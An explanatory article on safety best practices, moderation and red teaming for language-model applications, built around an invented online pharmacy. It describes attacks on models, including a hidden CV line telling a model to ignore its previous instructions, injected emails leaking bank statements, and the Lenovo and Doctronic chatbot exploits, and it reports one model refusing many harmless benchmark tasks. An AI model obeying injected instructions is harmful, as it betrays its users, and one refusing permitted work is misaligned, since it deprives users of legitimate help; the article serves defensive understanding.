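# Safety best practices, moderation and red teaming in language-model applications

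## What a language-model application is and how it can fail

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Most people use one through an application, which is a product that an organisation has built around a model and offered to the public, such as a shop's support assistant or a companion chatbot. Safety best practices, moderation and red teaming are three ways of keeping such a product from doing harm. Safety best practices are recommendations for designing and running an application. Moderation means classifying what users send, or what the model writes, against a content policy while the application runs, and acting on the result. Red teaming means deliberately searching for ways to make a system fail, with the owner's permission.

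OpenAI's developer documentation has separate guides to safety best practices, moderation and red teaming, but their subjects overlap. The moderation guide describes a classifier and leaves developers to decide what their application does when it flags something. *Red teaming* covers hostile test cases to run before launch. *Safety best practices* covers both subjects too. Its first recommendation is to use OpenAI's free moderation service, and its second is to red-team the application. It is less confusing to use "safety best practices" only for the guide's other recommendations, which cover such things as whether customers must log in, how much they can type, and when a person must review an answer before anyone relies on it.

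Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs, which offered language models to other businesses, published an early version of the list in a joint statement in June 2022. *Best practices for deploying language models* (OpenAI, 2022) sets out three principles: prohibit misuse, mitigate unintentional harm, and collaborate thoughtfully with stakeholders. It lists "content filtering", its term for moderation, as one of several ways to enforce usage rules, along with rate limits, monitoring for unusual activity and approving applications before launch. It does not mention red teaming by name, and the closest practice it mentions is "comprehensive model evaluation". The statement offers no evidence about which measures work, and the three companies expected to revise it substantially.

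The 2022 principles were written for companies that offer models. They treated businesses that build products on those models mainly as customers to approve and monitor, though the three companies did want model documentation to include safety best practices for particular uses. OpenAI's current guides are roughly that kind of documentation, and they are written for the businesses building the products.

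### One message through an application

This example uses an invented online pharmacy and invented figures. The pharmacy's assistant answers questions about medicines, looks up orders and issues refunds. It receives 1,000,000 messages a day, of which 1,000, or one in a thousand, are harmful requests, for instance from people who want a prescription drug without a prescription. Most of the other 999,000 are from people asking about their deliveries.

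One of these customers asks whether her order has shipped, and whether she can take the new tablets with the hay-fever pills she already has. Before her message reaches the model, it goes through input checks, software that can block a message, remove personal details or pass the conversation to a human. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents*, a guide to more autonomous applications, recommends checks that remove personal information and look for attempts to get round the model's rules, but warns that they are not foolproof on their own.

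Next, the application assembles the text that the model will work from. The system prompt comes first and contains the pharmacy's standing instructions in ordinary English: discuss only medicines and orders, refund only unopened parcels, and send questions about children's doses to a pharmacist. The application then adds documents it has looked up for this question, here the leaflets for the two medicines. Engineers call this step retrieval-augmented generation. The application also includes the customer's message.

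The model receives all of it as one stretch of text and continues that text. The continuation may be an answer or a request to run a tool, in this case the order lookup. The application runs the lookup, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. This can repeat several times before the model produces an answer. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, calls a system that loops in this way an "agent".

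Output checks come last, before the customer gets her answer. Model output can leave the application as text on a screen or as commands to other software. NIST points out that an application may build a command from the output and run it without human supervision. In the pharmacy, that command could issue a refund, and a check that covers only the text on the screen will miss it.

### Who controls which part

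The provider is the company that makes the language model and offers it to others. The deployer is the organisation that builds a product on the model and offers it to users, which in this example is the pharmacy. Together they control every part of the application, but they do not write all the text that passes through it.

| Part | Who decides about it | Whose words pass through it |
|---|---|---|
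| Login and message box | Deployer | The user's |
| Input checks | Deployer, sometimes with a classifier from the provider | The user's |
| System prompt | Deployer | The deployer's |
| Retrieved documents | Deployer, who picks the sources | Those of anyone who can write to a source |
| Model | Provider | Everyone's, in one stream |
| Tools | Deployer | The model's, plus whatever is in the records |
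| Output checks | Deployer, sometimes with a classifier from the provider | The model's |

The provider trains the model on a huge body of text, much of it from the internet, then on examples of good answers and on people's judgements of which answers are better. The model learns much of what to refuse in those last stages. The deployer inherits the trained model along with its weaknesses. As NIST notes, a flaw in one model can affect a wide range of applications, and each application adds risks by connecting the model to data such as customer records. If the provider publishes the model's weights, which are the numbers that make up the model, it also gives up some control. Anyone who has the weights can retrain the model, including to make it stop refusing.

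Providers also rank instructions by who gives them. OpenAI assigns each instruction an authority level based on whether it comes from OpenAI, a developer (here, the deployer) or a user, and trains its models to favour the higher level when two conflict. So a customer should not be able to replace the pharmacy's refund policy by typing a new one. However, the model learns this behaviour in training, and nothing in the software guarantees it. A careless deployer can also weaken this protection by pasting untrusted text into its own high-ranking instructions. OpenAI warns developers against this because an attacker who can write there has the most control.

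A dispute in Utah was about the difference between a chatbot and the whole application around a model. In a state pilot scheme, set out in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a company called Doctronic uses AI to renew routine prescriptions. A red-teaming firm, Mindgard, got a Doctronic chatbot to give unsafe dosage advice and alerted the company in January 2026, according to Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026). The article made the findings public that March. Doctronic replied that Mindgard had tested the wrong system. MedCity News (2026) reported the company as saying that the pilot's system takes the list of medicines from the patient's records, can renew only existing prescriptions, checks doses against outside clinical databases and refers anything unusual to a physician. Utah's AI office made the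 same argument, and The Next Web (2026) thought the distinction worth taking seriously.

If the description of the second version is accurate, other parts of the application would stop a tripled dose written by the model from reaching a patient. But Mindgard told MedCity News that it could neither prove nor disprove that this version existed, so the reassurance rests largely on the chatbot company's word. The chatbot that gave the bad advice was the one open to the public.

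### Four kinds of failure

An ordinary user can come to harm even when nobody attacks the application and nothing malfunctions. For example, a chatbot might give someone with an eating disorder the very low-calorie meal plan they asked for. OpenAI (2025), in its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, treats harm from following instructions as a separate category. It calls these cases "particularly challenging" because preventing the harm means overriding what the person asked for. The pharmacy faces a version of this problem when someone asks about the largest safe dose of a painkiller, since the question reads the same whether it comes from a careful parent or a person in crisis.

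In deliberate misuse, the user tries to get something that the application ought to refuse. *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier, 2024) mentions a person who tricked a car dealership's chatbot into selling them a car for $1. A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to break its own rules. NIST gives two broad reasons why jailbreaks work. First, models are trained both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful ones, and an attacker can use the first tendency to overcome the second, for instance by asking the model to play a character. Second, safety training covers a narrower range of inputs than the rest of training, so a model may refuse a request in English but comply with it in a less common language. Plenty of misuse needs no jailbreak, because some harmful requests look innocent enough for the model to answer.

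Prompt injection is text from a third party that a model treats as an instruction, although the third party has no authority to give one. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. One candidate hides a line in their CV, invisible to a human reader, telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. The recruiter has done nothing wrong and may never find out. In the pharmacy, a supplier could hide a line in a product description telling the model to steer customers towards the supplier's brand.

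Prompt injection works because instructions and data reach the model through the same channel. NIST compares the flaw to SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into an ordinary web form. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* warns that the two differ in an important way. Programmers can cure SQL injection because a database can keep commands and data strictly apart. A language model only predicts the next piece of a single run of text, so David C thinks prompt injection may never have a complete cure. There is also no single telltale phrase to search for. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, in which a con artist gives people a plausible reason to do the wrong thing.

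People often use "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" interchangeably. Schneier, for example, counts the $1 car as prompt injection. Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about language models, has complained about this habit and faulted an earlier edition of NIST's report, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, for classifying jailbreaks as prompt injection. The 2025 edition puts jailbreaks under "direct prompting attacks", a class in which the attacker is the user, but still calls some of these "direct prompt injection". The distinction matters because a deployer can ban a user who keeps trying jailbreaks, but when an injection comes from outside, the user is often the victim and banning them would achieve nothing. In OpenAI's example, an email misleads an assistant into sending the user's bank statements to a stranger.

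The remaining kind of failure is plain error, where the application gets something wrong without anyone trying to make it fail. In its guide to building agents, OpenAI gives the example that an agent "may offer a refund it's not supposed to", because it misread an ambiguous message or because the model made something up (hallucination). An agent can also accidentally leak private data by sending a connected service more than the user expected.

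Several of these causes can produce the same damage. Suppose the pharmacy refunds an order that does not qualify. The customer may have persuaded the assistant to do it, a line in a retrieved document may have prompted it, or the model may have misread the policy. The accounts will show the same sum in each case, so the pharmacy needs a record of the whole exchange, including the documents, to identify the cause.

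It is hard to establish how often each kind of failure happens. The best-known ranking comes from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of the most serious weaknesses in software. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) drew on hundreds of experts and thousands of real incidents for the latest edition of its Top 10 for language-model applications. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reported that practitioners again ranked prompt injection first. It would not have made the list based on the number of recorded incidents alone. Misinformation, OWASP's name for false or misleading output that looks credible, ranks seventh, although it is among the most common problems in the incident records.

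OWASP explains the low count by saying that security teams fight prompt injection hard, so few successful attacks reach a public database. That may well be right, but the count would also be low if attacks were rare. An error is probably also more likely to be recorded than a successful injection, because a customer can notice a ridiculous answer and complain, while a hidden instruction that works may go unnoticed. OWASP also defines prompt injection more broadly than David C's CV example suggests, since it includes input from the user as well as from outsiders. An incident count is useful for showing a deployer that a kind of failure happens. But unlike the pharmacy's invented 1,000 in 1,000,000, it has no total to divide by, so it can't be used to estimate the chance that the next message will cause such a failure.

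## Safety best practices: decisions about design and operation

A deployer can limit what a successful attack could achieve even if it cannot estimate how often attacks will succeed. If a pharmacy gives its assistant no refund tool, nobody can talk the assistant into issuing a refund. Safety best practices are decisions of this kind, which change what the application can do or who is responsible for what it does.

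Best practices usually reach deployers as guidance, and ignoring guidance does not in itself break a rule. This is true even when a government issues the guidance, as Singapore has done on testing. A standard is a specification, published by a recognised body, that an auditor can check a product against. A law binds everyone it covers, and a regulator or court can enforce it. A provider's terms of use are part of a contract, so the provider can cut off a customer who breaks them.

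OpenAI describes the safety identifier in its documentation as "recommended but not required", but warns on the same page that OpenAI may block a whole organisation for repeated policy violations. A deployer can leave out the identifier without penalty, but is then at greater risk of losing access because of what its users do.

### Narrowing what goes in and what comes out

In its current guide, OpenAI advises deployers to limit how much a user can type and how long an answer can be. It also suggests menus of validated options where an open text box isn't necessary. Menus reduce deliberate misuse, because a pharmacy customer who picks "Where is my order?" from a list can't type a jailbreak there. They don't protect against an instruction hidden in a supplier's product description, because that text never goes through the message box. They also make people fit their problem to the listed options,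 so a customer with questions about her parcel and her hay-fever pills would have to ask twice.

OpenAI also suggests returning existing, checked material where possible, such as the support article that best matches a customer's question. The model then only chooses an answer, so it cannot invent a refund policy, though it can still choose the wrong article. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) discusses a case close to the pharmacy's, a chatbot that answers questions from medicine leaflets. The paper proposes using the model only to find the relevant passages, which the application then shows word for word. All the text shown comes from the leaflet, but a hostile user could still steer the search so that it leaves out a warning.

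Beurer-Kellner and colleagues admit that this design is somewhat inflexible. The hay-fever customer would get a passage from each leaflet and have to work out for herself whether she can safely take the two medicines together.

A cheaper safeguard is prompt engineering, which here means writing clear standing instructions and adding a few examples of good answers. It makes off-topic or offensive answers less likely, even when a user tries to get them, but it doesn't rule them out.

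A limit on message length is also weak protection against a skilled attacker. In August 2025, researchers at Cybernews reported a flaw in Lena, Lenovo's customer-service chatbot. Exploiting it took a single 400-character message, according to Security Boulevard's *Flaw in Too-Trusting Lenovo Chatbot Could Have Let Hackers In* (2025). A limit short enough to block that message would also block many legitimate complaints about laptops.

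The message made the chatbot produce output that a web browser would run as code. TechRadar's *Lenovo's Lena AI chatbot could be turned into a secret hacker* reported that the researchers used this to obtain session cookies, the small files that keep someone logged in, from Lenovo's human support agents. With those cookies, an attacker could have taken over the agents' accounts and perhaps moved further into the company's network. Cybernews told Lenovo about the flaw, and Lenovo has since protected its systems.

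The model was easy to manipulate, but the theft also needed a web page that accepted the model's output without checking it. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, includes the researchers' list of faults, one of which was a web server that did not verify the chatbot's content. Programmers already know how to turn code into harmless text before a page displays it, and this fix takes little work and is effective whatever the model writes.

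### Registration, identifiers and reports

OpenAI recommends that users register and log in, and notes that asking for a credit card or identity card lowers the risk further. Registration helps against deliberate misuse by making it harder for someone to return after a ban. It can't prevent model errors and does little against prompt injection from outside. Some people will leave rather than log in, and a pharmacy, for example, might lose those with the most private questions.

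A safety identifier lets the provider tell users apart as well. The deployer turns each username or email address into a scrambled string that stays the same for that user, and sends it with each of the user's requests. OpenAI can then see, for example, that forty suspicious requests came from one person without learning the person's identity. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers*, documentation from a web-hosting company, lists Anthropic and Meta alongside OpenAI as providers that can receive these identifiers.

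OpenAI runs its own checks on the traffic that deployers send it, some of which it added with GPT-5, and sorts requests by risk. If an organisation's requests repeatedly reach the high risk levels, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, the whole organisation loses access to the model. In the pharmacy's case, requests from a few customers could therefore make the assistant unavailable to every customer.

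With identifiers, OpenAI can act against one user instead. It may delay an answer to run extra checks, and if it is confident that the user has broken its policies, it blocks the identifier. OpenAI currently describes these blocks as a response to suspicious biological or chemical activity, so they would probably stop few of the pharmacy's harmful requests, such as those for prescription drugs.

Provider-side checks can also produce errors that the deployer cannot correct. OpenAI cannot currently unblock an individual identifier, so a customer blocked by mistake may have no way to regain access. The deployer also has to stop customers who were rightly blocked from opening new accounts. In *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer complained that an appeal against an automated warning brought no explanation of which prompt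 had caused it. This single account doesn't show how often this happens.

User reports help with plain errors and unintended harm. OpenAI wants deployers to give users an easy way to report problems, and to have a person read the reports and respond. Handling reports takes staff time, and users can report a problem only after it has happened and they have noticed it, so reports will rarely reveal a successful prompt injection.

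OpenAI also tells deployers to explain the application's limitations to users, so that they don't rely on answers they ought to check. This takes very little effort, but it doesn't make the answers more accurate. In the same part of the guide, OpenAI gives the more demanding advice to consider whether a language model suits the purpose at all.

### Permissions that the model cannot change

Most of OpenAI's list concerns text. It has no entry on limiting tools, although a bad answer can lead to a lost payment when the model has access to them. The relevant security principle is least privilege, which means giving each part of a system only the access its job requires. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply it to a booking assistant, which should have the same access to a calendar as the person it works for. For a shop's support chatbot, they suggest that the software protect other customers'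 orders either by making them inaccessible for the whole session or by asking for the customer's credentials before an action such as a return.

Suppose the pharmacy's model can call a refund tool by supplying an order number and an amount. A well-designed tool is ordinary software that checks each request before it pays anything. It takes the customer's identity from the login and ignores any name the model supplies. It confirms that the order belongs to that customer, caps the refund at the price paid, sends the money only to the original card, and rejects a second refund for the same order. Even an attacker who completely fools the model can then get only refunds that pass these checks. If the tool instead paid whatever the model requested, the only protection would be a sentence in the system prompt about unopened parcels.

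These checks work the same way whatever caused the model's request, so the pharmacy can limit the loss from an attack it hasn't recognised.

However, software can only enforce a rule if it has the relevant facts, and no database records whether a parcel in someone's kitchen is still sealed. To enforce its policy, the pharmacy would have to hold each refund until someone at the warehouse had inspected the parcel, which would make honest customers wait. Permissions also do little to control the assistant's advice about medicines, because the software has no record to check before allowing a sentence about two tablets.

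### Designs that contain prompt injection

Permissions limit what a single tool call can do. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues argue that the whole application should be designed so that, once an agent has read untrusted text, that text cannot trigger an action with harmful side effects. They doubt that general-purpose agents can offer this guarantee with current models, so their six design patterns give up some generality.

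In the strictest pattern, the action selector, the model reads the customer's request and picks from a fixed list of actions, but does not receive the results. It cannot follow an instruction hidden in an order record because it does not read order records. The pharmacy's assistant could fetch a tracking link this way, but couldn't explain why the parcel was late.

The plan-then-execute pattern gives the model more freedom. The model writes its list of tool calls before it reads any outside text, and the software allows only those calls. If the plan contains an order lookup and an email, an instruction hidden in that text cannot add a refund, though it can still change what the email says.

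In the map-reduce pattern, separate copies of a model each read one document and may return only a narrow answer, such as "yes" or "no". If an application that rates products from customer reviews worked this way, a poisoned review would distort only its own rating.

The dual-LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, uses one model to call tools and another, without tools, to read untrusted text. The first model never reads that text or the second model's results, but it can pass the results on. For example, it can have an email sent to an address that the second model found in a letter. Code-then-execute develops this idea by having the model write a complete program for the task, which the software then runs.

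Context minimisation defends against jailbreaks by the user, which Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also call prompt injection. For example, once the model has turned a customer's message into a database query, the application deletes the message, so a demand for an enormous discount is gone before the model writes its reply. They recommend this pattern and the action selector for support chatbots. They support all six of their patterns with ten worked examples, but don't measure how much each pattern reduces usefulness.

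*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presents CaMeL, a code-then-execute system. One model receives only the user's request and writes a Python program to carry it out. A second model, which has no tools, processes any untrusted text the program encounters. A special interpreter runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and can check a security policy before every tool call. For instance, a policy might forbid emailing private data to anyone not authorized to read it. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts this with a sandbox, which restricts the parts of a system that a program can reach. If the sandbox allows email, an injected instruction can still send out private data in a plausible message.

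*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) measured how many ordinary tasks agents completed with and without CaMeL. One of the paper's authors helped design CaMeL. The researchers tested applications in which a coordinating agent delegates work to several others, and they ran CaMeL on every agent. They used 112 industrial maintenance tasks from AssetOpsBench and the 97 office, banking, messaging and travel tasks in MultiAgentDojo.

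| Model | AssetOpsBench, without CaMeL | AssetOpsBench, with CaMeL | MultiAgentDojo, without CaMeL | MultiAgentDojo, with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 82.1% | 86.6% | 73.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 67.0% | 69.1% | 53.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 64.3% | 78.4% | 38.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% | 55.4% | 76.3% | 42.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 64.3% | 20.5% | 27.8% | 13.4% |

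The drop in task success varies widely between models. GPT-5.5 lost 5.4 points on AssetOpsBench, within the margin of error, while Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite lost more than two-thirds of its successes. Claude Fable 5 refused many harmless MultiAgentDojo tasks, possibly because it recognised a security test. With those tasks left out, its success rate fell only from 91.1% to 84.4%.

Most of the failures occurred because an agent under CaMeL commits to a program before it has seen any data, so it cannot add a step when the data requires one. In the pharmacy, an order lookup might show that the order went out in two parcels. An ordinary agent would look up the second parcel, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already allowed for that case.

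On MultiAgentDojo, CaMeL reduced the average rate of successful injections from 12.9% to 0.2%. The remaining attacks succeeded when one agent copied untrusted text into its instructions to another, and a modified version of CaMeL that kept untrusted text separate from instructions stopped them all. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in the benchmark without CaMeL, so adding it would lower task success by 13 points with no measured security benefit. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding from this that GPT-5.5 doesn't need the protection, because attackers who adapt to their target have succeeded against every leading model in a large public competition. CaMeL limits attacks whether or not the model recognises them, and a benchmark of known attacks is a poor test of that benefit.

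The researchers ran CaMeL without any security policies, so the results show only the effect of separating the program from the data. This separation prevents untrusted data from adding a step to the program, but the data can still influence which existing steps the program takes. If the pharmacy's program includes "if the parcel has come back, issue the refund", a false note in the record could set off the refund, so the refund tool would still need its own checks.

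### When human review catches errors

OpenAI recommends that, "wherever possible", a person review outputs before anyone uses them, especially in high-stakes fields and for code. Review could in principle stop any kind of failure. For example, a pharmacist can notice a wrong dose whatever caused it. But Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded reviewers may approve unsafe actions, and experiments suggest that this concern is justified.

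Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 messages from patients, each with a reply drafted by AI. Four of the drafts contained errors, and the physicians could edit every draft before sending it, according to PCMedProject's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that between 13 and 15 of the 20 failed to deal adequately with the errors. This was a simulation, and the physicians may have taken more care with real patients, but they would also have had less time.

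The preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial held in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 with physicians trained in AI. Each physician worked through six diagnostic cases and could use or ignore suggestions from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into the suggestions for three of the cases. That group's average accuracy was 73.3%, against 84.9% for the group given error-free suggestions, according to the medical newsletter AI-Rx.

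The difference is 11.6 points, and the reported effect of 14 points presumably includes a statistical adjustment. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, they were about 23 points apart on the other three. Misplaced trust may not explain that whole gap, because the comparison group had correct suggestions for the same cases. Neither group worked without AI, so part of the gap could be the benefit of good advice.

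Reviewers also seem to get worse with repetition. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask for permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. On its own, that figure is weak evidence of inattention, because most of the requests are probably for harmless commands.

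Hyrax, a software blog, reports that testers in an Anthropic test stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They stopped about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier stopped 937 of the same commands.

In August 2026 Anthropic made automatic checking the default on several of its subscription plans. OpenAI's general guide still favours human review wherever possible, while Anthropic has moved away from it for routine commands in this product. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, since the agent it sells is more useful when it doesn't have to stop and ask. Even so, 5% is a very low rate for a safeguard meant to catch dangerous commands.

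People do better when they have something substantial to judge. Hyrax also reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes. A rejection may only mean that the user wanted something else, but the rate suggests that people read plans more carefully than repeated permission requests. *For the record*, a review of research on software that writes up medical consultations, cites evidence that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A wrong word in such a note is visible on the page, but omissions are harder to spot because the reviewer has to realise what is missing.

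This makes OpenAI's advice on how to review outputs more useful than its advice to review them wherever possible. OpenAI recommends giving reviewers whatever they need to verify an output, such as the original notes behind a summary. Without the notes, a reviewer may have no way to tell whether a fluent summary leaves out something important.

Careful review also takes time. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in real-world pilots almost always had to edit AI drafts before sending them, and that time savings were inconsistent. If the pharmacy spent one minute reviewing each of its 1,000,000 daily messages, it would need more than 2,000 people working eight-hour days. Most of them would spend the day approving answers about deliveries, the sort of repetitive work that wore down Anthropic's testers.

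The pharmacy would do better to send its reviewers a small number of cases, such as questions about children's doses and refunds above a certain sum. The pharmacist who checks a dose should see the draft answer, the customer's question, the child's age and weight, and the leaflet. The pharmacy could also record how often its pharmacists change a draft. If they almost never do, either the drafts are very good or the pharmacists have stopped reading them, and someone would have to recheck a sample to find out which.

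## Moderation: classifying content and acting on the result

If the pharmacy wants its pharmacists to see only the difficult cases, it needs software to pick them out of a million messages a day. Moderation, which checks each message or answer against a written policy, can do part of that job.

A model learns in training to refuse some requests with answers such as "I can't help with that", and a jailbreak that overcomes this training also removes the refusal. A moderation classifier is separate software that can stop a request before the model receives it, or stop an answer that the model should have refused to write. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes classifiers as an extra layer around models that the company also trains to respond safely.

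Moderation also has an older meaning: deciding what people may post to one another on forums and social networks. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) divides that work into four stages: labelling examples, detecting abuse, handling reviews and appeals, and auditing the whole system. A language-model application needs all four too. However, a forum post has a human author and often a human target who can report it, whereas software writes half of the conversation in the pharmacy's chat. The pharmacy can therefore replace a bad answer before anyone reads it, but no one besides the customer is there to complain.

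Messages to chatbots also differ from social-media comments. Kath and colleagues cite research that found that classifiers trained on social-media comments did poorly on ToxicChat, a collection of real messages to a chatbot. People often abuse chatbots with jailbreaks, which may contain no insults.

### From a written policy to an action

Suppose the pharmacy's policy prohibits helping anyone get a prescription drug without a prescription, prohibits threats against staff, and requires special handling of messages about suicide. These are separate categories because they need different responses. The classifier gives each message a score in each category, and the pharmacy sets a threshold for each category, above which the application acts. With a threshold of 0.6 for threats, a message that scores 0.7 triggers an action and one that scores 0.5 goes through.

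The simplest action is to block the message or answer. The application can also rewrite an answer, for instance by replacing it with a checked passage from a leaflet, or route the conversation to a person. If a customer keeps sending prohibited requests, the application can restrict the account.

Some of these actions do more harm than others when they are mistaken. If the application wrongly blocks a customer's question, she can rephrase it, but if she loses her account, she may also lose access to her repeat prescriptions. The pharmacy might therefore require several confirmed violations before it restricts an account. Blocking can also be a bad response to a message that the classifier flagged correctly, such as one from a customer who writes that he wants to die.

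### OpenAI's moderation endpoint

OpenAI offers a free moderation endpoint, an address where programs send requests and get replies. Its developer guide, *Moderation*, explains how to use it. The method comes from a 2022 paper by Markov and colleagues, *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*. The current model dates from September 2024. According to OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024), it builds on GPT-4o, accepts images as well as text, and added the two categories for illicit acts.

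OpenAI's omni-moderation model has 13 categories, six broad and seven narrower. *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports the area under the precision-recall curve for each. This measures how well the model's scores separate violating text from the rest across all thresholds, and a perfect classifier would get 1.

| Broad category | Accuracy | Narrower categories, with accuracy |
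|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 0.832 | Threatening, 0.637 |
| Hate | 0.790 | Threatening, 0.711 |
| Illicit | 0.747 | Violent, 0.725 |
| Self-harm | 0.841 | Intent, 0.826; instructions, 0.673 |
| Sexual | 0.950 | Minors, 0.872 |
| Violence | 0.875 | Graphic, 0.822 |

This measure tends to be lower for categories that are rare in the test data, so comparisons between rows are only rough, and the low figure for threatening harassment doesn't necessarily mean that threats are hard to recognise. The tests also date from the model's release in September 2024.

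The endpoint returns a score between 0 and 1 and a yes-or-no verdict for each category, along with one overall flag. In the guide's example, a frame from a war film scores 0.86 for violence and 0.38 for graphic violence, and only the first counts as a violation. OpenAI tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy rather than as an automatic decision to block.

A deployer can send text to the endpoint in a separate request, or ask for scores on both the user's input and the model's output when requesting an answer from the model. In the second case, the model generates its answer regardless of the scores, so the application has to check them before it displays the answer or takes any action. Many chatbots stream their answers, displaying the text as the model generates it. The scores then arrive only after the answer is complete, when the customer may have already read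 most of it. The pharmacy could stream answers about deliveries and hold back answers about medicines until the check has finished.

The output scores can also be misleading. If a customer asks how many tablets would kill him, the model should decline to say, mention suicide and give a crisis line number. OpenAI warns that such a refusal can still trigger a flag because it discusses harmful content. An application that blocked every flagged answer would sometimes withhold the crisis line number from a customer who needed it.

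The endpoint sometimes returns an error instead of scores, and the deployer has to decide in advance what the application will do when that happens. If it lets unchecked text through, a fault at OpenAI leaves the pharmacy without moderation, but if it blocks that text, the same fault shuts down the assistant. OpenAI's sample programs stop with an error, which is the cautious choice, but the pharmacy might prefer to keep order tracking available and shut down only the medicines chat.

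OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind the endpoint, and warns that policies relying on particular scores may need recalibration. The changes may be small, since OpenAI said when it launched the 2024 model that scores would be much more consistent across future versions. But a threshold of 0.6 could still flag different messages after an upgrade. The pharmacy should keep a set of its own messages with correct labels, score them again after each upgrade, and move the threshold if the error rates have changed.

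### Harms outside the fixed categories

The 13 categories fit the pharmacy's policy badly. OpenAI defines "illicit" as content that gives advice or instruction on committing illicit acts, with "how to shoplift" as an example. A customer's request for antibiotics without a prescription may not meet that definition, because it asks for a product rather than advice. No category covers a wrong dose, an undeserved refund or a prompt injection. The endpoint checks what the model sends to a tool and what the tool returns, but a refund request for an opened parcel contains nothing hateful, sexual or violent for it to flag.

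Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested classifiers on harmful requests in finance, medicine and law in *ExpGuard*. They collected technical terms from Wikipedia and had GPT-4o write separate harmful and harmless requests around them. One medical request asks how to give an enema using solutions made for feeding patients through a vein. It contains no alarming word, and a reader needs medical knowledge to see the danger.

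Choi and colleagues scored the results with F1, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of violations the classifier catches. F1 is low if either share is low. On the medical requests, OpenAI's moderation service scored 1.0 out of 100 and Microsoft's scored 21.7. WildGuard, an openly available guard model, scored 81.0, and their model, ExpGuard, scored 91.2.

Much of the near-total failure suggested by a score of 1.0 is probably due to a mismatch between policies. Choi and colleagues count "unqualified professional advice" and "misinformation" as harms, and OpenAI's endpoint has no such categories. Any version older than September 2024 would also have lacked the illicit categories. ExpGuard had an advantage because its training data came from the same process as the test. Experts in banking checked the financial labels, while the medical labels rest on agreement among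 three language models. The experiment is a poor guide to how well OpenAI's service detects its intended targets, but it does show that a pharmacy relying on that service alone would have almost no moderation of dangerous medical requests.

### Guard models that read the deployer's policy

OpenAI explains that a traditional classifier learns from thousands of examples that people have labeled safe or unsafe under a policy, without being given the policy itself. It is fast and cheap to run, but adding a rule requires new labeled examples and more training.

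In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a guard model that takes a written policy and a piece of content and returns a verdict with its reasoning. The deployer can change a rule by editing a sentence in the policy. The model's weights are public, so the pharmacy could run it on its own computers without sending customers' medical questions to another company.

The *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, by OpenAI and ROOST, a non-profit that supports open safety tools, recommends a policy in four parts: instructions, definitions, criteria, and examples close to the boundary. The pharmacy could list "asks us to supply a prescription-only drug without a prescription" as a violation and "asks whether a drug needs a prescription" as acceptable. The guide advises against vague words such as "generally" and "usually", and suggests sending ambiguous cases to a person. In early tests, policies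 of 400 to 600 tokens (very roughly 300 to 450 English words) worked best, and adding more policies to the same request made the model slightly less accurate.

OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) gives the larger version an accuracy of 46.3% when it applies several policies at once, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5 in its reasoning mode and 52.2% for a tool that OpenAI uses internally. These scores are low partly because an answer counts as correct only if the verdict is right under every policy. A model that was right 90% of the time on each of seven unrelated policies would score only 48%. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, so readers can't calculate the accuracy on a single policy. On two public test sets, the larger version's F1 scores were 82.9 and 79.3. OpenAI made all of these measurements itself.

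OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform its guard model. Running the guard model on all content is slow and takes a lot of computing power. For subjects such as self-harm, OpenAI uses a small, fast classifier to find relevant content, then examines only that content with its internal reasoning tool. Even so, this kind of reasoning used as much as 16% of total computing in some recent launches. Developers can also use a written policy to generate training examples for a faster classifier, as Anthropic did for its Constitutional Classifiers.

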